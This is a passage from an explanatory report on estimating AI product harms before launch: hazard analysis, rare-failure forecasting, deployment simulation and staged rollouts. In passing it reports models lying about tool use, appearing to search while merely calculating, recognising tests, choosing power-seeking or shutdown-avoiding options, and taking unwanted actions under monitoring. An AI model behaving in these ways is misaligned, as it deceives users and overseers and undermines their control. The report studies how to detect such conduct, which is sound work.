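A model update could cause the same harm. The company might have tested memory with a model that questioned strange claims, then replaced that model with a more agreeable one without testing the new model with memory. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon treat this as a type of loss scenario that conventional STPA does not typically consider, because engineers developed the method for systems whose capabilities stay fixed.

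### The hazard that the FMEA missed

In the missing-feedback scenario, the memory component saves what the user said and retrieves a subject the user cares about, and the classifier judges each conversation as accurately as it was designed to. An FMEA of these functions would have no row for the harm, because none of them fails.

A thoughtful FMEA team might still find this gap, for example by listing "notice when a user is deteriorating" as a function of the classifier, but nothing in the procedure would lead the team to do so. STPA requires the team to draw the link from the classifier to the review team and write down what information it carries, which makes the gap fairly easy to see.

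Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give a similar case from their study of a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. An auditor who examined only the warning model could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. An analyst can see this hazard only by considering the data, the model and the doctor together.

For the memory feature, the STPA would lead to new requirements. The company could monitor patterns across conversations, retest memory after each model update, and stop treating repetition as a sign of relevance. Monitoring has a serious drawback, because the company would be keeping a closer watch on the users who share the most. STPA doesn't provide a way to decide whether the benefit justifies this. It also doesn't score hazards as FMEA does, so a team that finds forty of them needs another way to decide which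 to fix first. The two methods work better together than alone, with STPA used to find problems that arise between components and FMEA used to check each component in detail.

### Evidence on whether the methods find more hazards

A good trial of FMEA or STPA would give the same AI feature to similar teams, have some use one of these methods while others brainstormed, and later check which teams had listed the harms that occurred. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published such a trial for an AI product. Recent studies have mostly adapted the methods or applied them to new problems.

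The largest study of practitioners' opinions is by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, who interviewed 30 people working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes with an example from outside AI (a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA), then discussed it with the participant for about ten.

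The participants agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They noticed that FMEA offered no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They liked that STPA began with the people affected and what they could lose, but thought it would need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

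The participants' most serious doubt was about general-purpose models. An engineer can list the functions of a tyre, but a large language model has no separate part for each thing it can do. Participants also wondered how to analyse a system with no defined use, or many different uses. The memory feature avoids some of this difficulty because it is a specific addition with a known purpose. This suggests that these methods suit feature launches better than whole models.

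The participants gave first impressions, and none had expertise in safety engineering. The interviews show that the methods appeal to potential users, but not that the methods would help them find more hazards.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon went further by applying STPA to three systems: the sepsis warning, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They based the sepsis analysis mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the developers. For the insulin pump, they met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people. This work led to PHASE, their guideline for using STPA on AI.

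Rismani, Dobbe and Moon concluded that the steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) transfer to AI with some changes. They recommend that analysts consider a wider range of losses, such as the loss of creativity or privacy, and study how a company develops and uses a model as well as the model itself. The three cases are varied enough to make this convincing, but the lead author did each analysis, with the co-authors reviewing it, and no second team analysed the same systems using a different method. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest having several analysts compare their lists.

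Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for a frontier AI system and found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but it is again one analyst's demonstration. The AI company safety frameworks he reviewed mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to make STPA practical for ordinary software teams by giving much of the work to a language model. Their example was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which they chose because it looked harmless. With the model's help, they listed 20 groups of people the chatbot could affect, 145 losses for those groups, and 1,159 hazards. The hazard analysis took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

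The researchers and the model then merged similar entries, which left 50 distinct hazards, so most of the 1,159 entries were repetitive. The shorter list is uneven. In one entry, the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, a real hazard that the researchers said they would not otherwise have anticipated. Another entry is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard.

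The later steps may be more valuable than the long list. Hong and colleagues had designed a monitoring system for the chatbot, but when they checked it for unsafe control actions, they realised the design was naive because nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly or keep responding after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a monthly check with the operator. However, their position paper has only one worked example, and they did not test whether other developers would get similar results.

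The most informative check of FMEA against real events comes from hospitals. Two teams of health professionals in England each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the failures they listed with incidents that staff had reported over three years.

Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports. The remaining two involved prescriptions that specified the wrong route for the drug to enter the body.

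These teams knew the process well and still missed its most commonly reported failure. An AI company analysing a new feature has much less experience to draw on, so it will probably not do better. The evidence is limited, however. Twenty-two incidents is a small number, staff don't report everything that goes wrong, and the study didn't compare FMEA with ordinary brainstorming, which might have done worse.

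STPA might have helped here. The first type of unsafe control action on its checklist is a needed action that is not taken. A team that asked what would happen if a nurse did not give a dose would have been unlikely to overlook omitted doses. Asking the same question about the memory feature identified the case in which the chatbot never receives the warning about psychosis. This is a good reason to use STPA's checklist, though nobody compared it with the method used in the hospitals.

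### Tools that help teams list harms

Many product teams will never carry out a full FMEA or STPA. Researchers have built lighter tools for these teams. The tools mostly help with the early task of thinking of who could be harmed and how.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that takes a description of how a company plans to use an AI system and generates examples of possible harm to different people. It does this by combining common kinds of problematic AI behaviour with the people affected. For the memory feature, combining "reveals private information" with "someone living with a violent partner" would lead quickly to the deletion fault.

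In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built on this approach with a tool that works while someone is writing the instructions for an AI application. It displays news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest how the application might be used, whom it might affect and what harms it might cause. The developer can edit these suggestions. In their preliminary study at Google, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms while writing instructions for a model.

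Wang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 42 people who build AI prototypes. Participants first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. In three groups of 14, they then practised on another application using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or an existing written guide. Finally, they listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

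People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. The group with the written guide showed almost no change. Participants did the final task without the tools, so the tools seem to have taught people something. But the final task came soon after the practice, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

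A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. Seven raters judged how likely and severe the harms were, and the average ratings did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the extra harms were as important as the others. The low agreement is also a reason for caution about any method that depends on people scoring severity.

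The change in how participants thought may matter more than the number of harms they identified. Before using a tool, most began with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Wang and colleagues compare this approach to FMEA. Afterwards, more of them began by asking who would use the feature and for what. Farsight also led more participants to consider harms that could occur when the feature worked as expected, such as students using it to cheat on homework, and the FMEA of the memory feature missed harms of this kind.

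Stories may widen people's thinking in a similar way. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some participants read short fictional accounts of people using health applications. Their answers were spread fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, whereas 79.1% of answers from participants who had not read the stories concerned privacy or well-being. A more even spread isn't necessarily better, because privacy may be the main risk of a given product.

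Prospective users can also write the scenarios. Kristian Hammond, who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), recommends this in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*. A company building a tool for journalists, for instance, should ask journalists how the tool could help and hurt them, because they know the work. For the memory feature, the company could ask people who have recovered from psychosis and staff at a shelter for victims of domestic violence. They would probably think of the two main hazards in this section faster than engineers would.

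User studies of such tools have often not measured the harms found. According to Wang and colleagues, the evaluation of AHA! consisted of interviews with responsible AI researchers. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026), 30 design professionals watched one video about a library of AI capabilities and another about a set of cards on values and harms, then rated both for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. The ratings were high, but a team can enjoy using a tool and still overlook an important harm.

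The risks identified also have to be specific enough to act on. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs the language model in its tool to avoid risks such as "Creates bias in the system". It gives "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a better example, which a developer could quickly test.

### Multiplying the scores

The risk priority number is mathematically flawed because it multiplies severity, occurrence and detection scores, which are *ordinal*. Ordinal scores give an order but not the distance between ranks. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, although the scale establishes only that it is worse.

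Shebl and colleagues show how multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection can mislead. A failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one that scores 8, 3 and 8, though the second is far more serious. If the severity of each rises by one point, the first product rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the less serious failure looks clearly worse. The products can also take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, so gaps between them mean little.

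The memory feature's scores have the same weakness. The deletion fault scored 216 because the team gave it 8 for detection difficulty. A team with more faith in its testing might have given it 3. The score would then be 9×3×3 = 81, and the new vegetarian's recipes, at 96, would rank first.

The car industry, which uses FMEA heavily, has largely accepted this criticism. AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that the handbook replaces the risk priority number with a table of action priorities. A team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but it looks up the combination in the table instead of multiplying the scores. The table gives one of three priority rankings, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*.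 Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection, as the software company PTC notes in its manual.

This solves the arithmetic problem, but the scores are still team members' opinions. In the hospital study, the FMEA teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also found that team members' scores varied considerably and that the method of combining them changed which failures ranked first.

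Ashley and Armitage suggest having the team agree on each score through discussion, because this exposes disagreements. Exposing disagreements also seems the best use of the scores for an AI feature. If one engineer gives the deletion fault 3 for detection and another gives it 8, it is more useful to find out whether anyone has tested deletion than to average the scores. The team can then use the final number as a rough guide to what to discuss first, but should not use it to decide whether to launch.

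### The time it takes

*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises a team doing its first, narrowly defined FMEA to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings. That is not much time for a feature with 100 million users, but the guide recommends spreading it over four to six meetings, one or two weeks apart. The work could therefore take three to ten weeks, and an AI company may release several updates in that time.

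A company could hold the meetings closer together, and it would not need to start again for each launch. VDA QMC describes "baseline" FMEAs, which record lessons from earlier products and serve as the starting point for new ones. Once a company had analysed its memory feature, it could review only the parts that a new release affected. It would need to count the model as one of those parts, because a more agreeable model changes the memory feature's risks even if the memory code stays the same.

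STPA can take longer, but Mylius argues that a modest effort can produce useful results early if the team starts with the worst losses. He cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and Google judged in hindsight that catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study concerned reliability rather than harm to users, but it took little effort for a company of that size.

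Language models can speed up writing the analysis, but they are less reliable at judging what they have written. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews such tools and reports that language models help generate failure modes, causes and effects, but estimate the three scores inconsistently and need human checking. Hong and colleagues worry that developers will rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training will produce a more superficial analysis.

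One remedy is to build the checking into the tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA assistant instructed to stop after each major section and ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain further. It must also encourage the engineer to challenge its findings. This should help an engineer who has time to think, but one facing hundreds of generated hazards the day before a launch may simply approve them all.

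The harder obstacle is that companies reward launches. People interviewed by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues said that product teams had little reason to welcome work that could delay a release and did not count towards their own performance. Faster tools reduce the work the analysis takes, but they don't give anyone the authority or the incentive to act on the findings.

### Harms that analysts fail to imagine

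Both methods depend on people thinking of the right possibilities. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses, and one researcher interviewed by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". STPA's checklist helps, but only for the losses and control actions that the analysts wrote down. If nobody lists damage to a user's relationships as a possible loss, the analysis will not reveal threats to those relationships.

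Hammond argues that companies should try to anticipate harm even if they can't anticipate all of it. He proposes looking at past incidents, questioning the assumptions behind the business, and asking prospective users for scenarios. For example, a company that earns money from time spent on its chatbot could ask how the memory feature would differ if customers paid a flat fee and the company earned nothing extra from nightly visits. Hammond admits that these techniques won't uncover every problem, but they make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

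To help teams find relevant past incidents, Farsight searches for reports whose wording resembles the developer's instructions to the model. *RiskLens* (2026) examines whether it helps to match incidents on a product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes instead. This could matter for the memory feature, because a relevant incident might involve a different kind of product that also kept personal information and served vulnerable people.

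People outside the company can correct the control structure, which is STPA's map of the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers invited people committed to the public interest, whom STPA teams do not usually consult, to help draw this map, and later used their input in the full analysis. Outsiders may know about controls that the company has forgotten, such as a friend or doctor who would normally challenge a user's false belief but whom the user has stopped seeing.

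Some harms will still appear only after release. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of social media posts to find emerging harms from AI. The software found surges of posts about grief over AI companions, and about the privacy and security of agents, after particular events and product releases. A company could add such harms to its FMEA or STPA and check for them before the next launch. But people post about a harm only once they have recognised it, so a user who still holds a false belief that a chatbot keeps confirming won't report it.

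## Predicting rare failures before launch

A team that has listed the right hazards still doesn't know how often each one will occur. Teams usually estimate this by running the new version on some test conversations and counting the failures. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones, mostly because a rare fault may not appear in a limited number of conversations.

### What a clean test result means

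Suppose a team tests n conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, any rate above 3/n would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. The team can therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

For 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

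Suppose a failure happens in 1 of 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the team would find nothing and launch, and the failure would then occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before launch, the team would need about 300,000 test conversations.

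These calculations assume that the test conversations are independent, that they have the same mix of situations as real use, and that the grader recognises every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful. For example, ten thousand prompts by the same few engineers may cover only a few hundred different situations. The count also depends on how the team defines failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish. The ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition.

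One good answer to a prompt is also weak evidence that the next will be good, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

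### How many users an A/B test needs

An A/B test can provide far more data, because real users supply the conversations. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a certain problem is equally common, and a new version would raise its rate to 0.10%. With 500 million weekly users, the increase would be 150,000 people a week.

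The standard formula for the number of users needed in each arm of the test is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.0010. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the versions don't differ. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The test therefore needs about 148,000 users in each arm.

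With that many users, the team would expect about 104 cases with the old version and 148 with the new one. The gap between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 16 from chance alone, so a gap of 44 usually stands out. With 10,000 users in each arm, the team would expect 7 and 10 cases, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

A smaller rise is much harder to detect. Going from 0.07% to 0.08% would take almost 1.2 million users in each arm.

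A large company can easily find 148,000 users, but it also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The formula assumes that the company assigns users at random, counts each user once, compares the arms only once, at the end, and uses a classifier that makes no mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags another 0.1% of users in each arm, the test needs about 322,000 users per arm, because the real cases are mixed with false ones.

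Harm that builds up over weeks is even harder to detect. Suppose the new version's effect grows steadily and reaches the full 0.03 percentage points in the eighth week. After two weeks, the difference is a quarter of that, and detecting it would take about 2 million users in each arm. If the effect doesn't begin until the fourth week, a two-week test can't detect it, no matter how many users it includes.

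Harm may also be concentrated in a few people. If all the cases come from a vulnerable 1% of users, the rate among them rises from 7% to 10%. A company that could identify these people in advance would need to check only about 1,350 of them in each arm. But identifying them means collecting sensitive information about their health.

Counting conversations instead of users can also mislead a team when a few people account for most of the bad conversations. For example, 150 of them might come from 150 people or from five heavy users. The formula treats conversations as independent, so in the second case it would make the team far too confident. Counting each user once avoids this, though the team should also record how severe each case was.

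### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures leaves out near misses. Two prompts may both produce acceptable answers in a test, even though one would produce a bad answer once in a billion attempts and the other once in fifty. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

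They start from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. The forecast then takes these steps:

1. Take a sample of perhaps 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after launch.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
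4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score higher.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
6. To forecast for n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies record values such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows the one called the Gumbel distribution, which makes log S fall in a straight line at high scores. They have some theoretical reasons for this choice, but they base it mainly on how well the line fits.

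For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. So the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, even though the test itself might not have produced a single bad answer.

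Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. A hundred million prompts, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of a bad answer, would produce about ten bad answers.

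### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for help. They tested four versions of Claude, using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that Claude would produce one fixed harmful sentence.

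The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. An underestimate could lead a developer to launch a dangerous model.

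In another experiment, closer to accidental harm, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that set Claude up as an ordinary assistant for work such as sales or medicine. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. They were most interested in cases where no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely choice. In these cases, their predictions of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. Their method was much better at predicting how often Claude would make misaligned choices, with an average error of about one order of magnitude instead of four.

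The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much. The line also depends on only ten prompts, which another sample might not have contained. The most serious limitation is that the method assumes test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

A small sample from the right source can still lack a rare kind of prompt that a large deployment will contain, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tried the forecasting method on real users' prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no forecasting method can make up for that. For instance, a thousand conversations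 with healthy users may not reveal how a chatbot with memory will respond to someone in a psychotic episode.

One proposal is instead to train the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line more closely. This reduced forecast errors in experiments, including on the toxic prompts, but developers would still need to check that it works for the kinds of harm they care about.

A high forecast of rare failures seems a good reason to delay a launch and investigate, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the launch is safe.

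### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Step 2 of the forecast requires many samples if a bad answer appears only once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives bad answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each bad answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular bad answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts across all samples estimates the real model's failure rate.

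The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy in two small models, though on only 20 leading questions. The researchers chose these because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing a sycophantic answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second version by spending more of the sampling budget on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

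A precise estimate for one prompt may still be of little use, because real users will phrase the same question in thousands of ways, and the phrasing can change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with one rewording.

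*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into easier steps. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, and one in ten of those leads to a very long one, the combined probability is one in a hundred. Adding steps makes it possible to estimate much smaller probabilities. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and as few as 200 trials can be enough. The choice of prompts matters just as much here. The method generates them from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

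### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get more realistic prompts by reusing what people have already written. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 and called it "production evaluations". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested its successor, deployment simulation, on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

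One company takes random user messages from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that point, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after launch. An automated audit also looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. After the launch, the same grader assesses real conversations so the company can check its forecast.

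Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. These are good results, but some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were poor.

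| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the sharp rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted a slight fall in the rates of emotional reliance and delusions, and both rose. Assuming no change would have been more accurate for these two. Across all 20 categories, replay did no better than that assumption on the researchers' main statistical measure. OpenAI improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

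Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system, which engineers can reduce. Emotional reliance may also be hard to predict because the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation that the old model shaped. Over many replies, a warmer model might gradually draw a user into a different kind of conversation. This is speculative, because OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns in early experiments.

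Replaying past conversations probably works better for testing a model update than a new feature. For example, conversations with a chatbot that has no memory don't show what people will confide once it remembers them. OpenAI acknowledges that old conversations may be a poor guide after a major product change.

It also can't reveal very rare failures. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed their audit would notice a new misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. For them to be confident of seeing that many examples, the true rate had to be about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring any behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

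Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The results were still informative about ordinary chat but much worse for misbehaviour involving agents.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A model given one real and one simulated session did no better than chance at identifying the real one.

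OpenAI used a similar simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about how Astra behaves when OpenAI's staff use it for coding, but the public may use an agent less carefully.

### Staged rollout as a measurement

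A staged rollout can detect what earlier tests missed, but only if each stage is large enough and lasts long enough. The table shows what a company could expect to find in one week. It assumes accurate measurement, random assignment, and a comparison group of equal size that keeps the old version.

| Users with the new version | Rarest problem with a 95% chance of affecting at least one user | Smallest rise from 0.07% with an 80% chance of detection |
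|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 users | to 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 users | to 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 users | to 0.08% |

A rollout stage of 10,000 users can reveal crashes and obvious faults, but a problem affecting 0.07% of users would have to triple before the company could expect to notice. The company can detect somewhat smaller increases by using a much larger comparison group, since most people still have the old version during a rollout.

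The comparison group should run at the same time as the new version. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. A company that only compared this week with last week could easily blame the new version for a seasonal change, or miss a change that the new version caused. Volunteers are a poor substitute for randomly chosen users, because people who sign up for early access may be more experienced or more forgiving.

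The company should monitor the harms its hazard analysis identified, using the same classifiers for both versions. For the memory feature, these harms might include agreement with a false belief across several conversations and deleted memories that reappear. User complaints and human review of randomly sampled conversations can reveal problems the classifiers don't cover. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which can rise before any failure occurs.

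Before the rollout begins, the company should decide what would make it stop, because by the second week people will have reasons to explain away bad news. If a harm is serious and clearly caused by the new version, such as an agent deleting a user's files without permission, one confirmed case may be enough to pause. For a problem that also occurs with the old version, the company needs a statistical threshold.

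That threshold has to allow for repeated checks. If the two versions are identical, a team that checks the accumulating data ten times and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Requiring a result at about the 1% level at each check brings that rate back to 5%. A cautious company might accept more false alarms, since a needless pause is usually less serious than a missed harm.

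Stopping also requires someone with the authority and the means to do it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began with a restricted period of internal use, during which its monitoring system could alert staff who could stop the model's work. OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions. Before restarting, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. This was a sensible check on known failures, but it didn't test whether the safeguards would catch new ones. In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

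A rollout of a few weeks will miss harms that take longer to appear. A user may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and someone who follows bad tax advice may not learn of the mistake for a year. To look for slow harms, a company can withhold a new feature from a small, randomly chosen group for six months after everyone else gets it. This is practical for a chatbot's memory feature, which the company can switch off, but harder for a new model, because the company would have to keep running the old one.

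Even a long trial comparing users with and without a feature can miss harms that depend on how many people have it. If a tool makes convincing fake photographs, a trial with 1% of users may cause little trouble, while a full release could make people doubt genuine photographs. Users without the tool would be affected too, so comparing the two groups would understate the harm.

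## Measuring emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is one of the harms that develop too slowly for a short test to detect. To measure it, a developer has to follow people for weeks, analyse their conversations and ask about their lives.

OpenAI first tried to measure emotional reliance because of advanced voice mode, announced in May 2024, which let people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious in a live demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound, according to a *New York Times* investigation of November 2025. Outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when they finished with it. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial and an analysis of real use, both published in March 2025.

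### The voice-mode trial

For the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with a more expressive manner. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation topic, which was personal (such as what the participant felt most grateful for), non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology) or chosen by the participant.

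This made nine groups. The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished, with at least 99 in each group.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at separation from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life). The table gives the main regression coefficients. The voice results are adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot.

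| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

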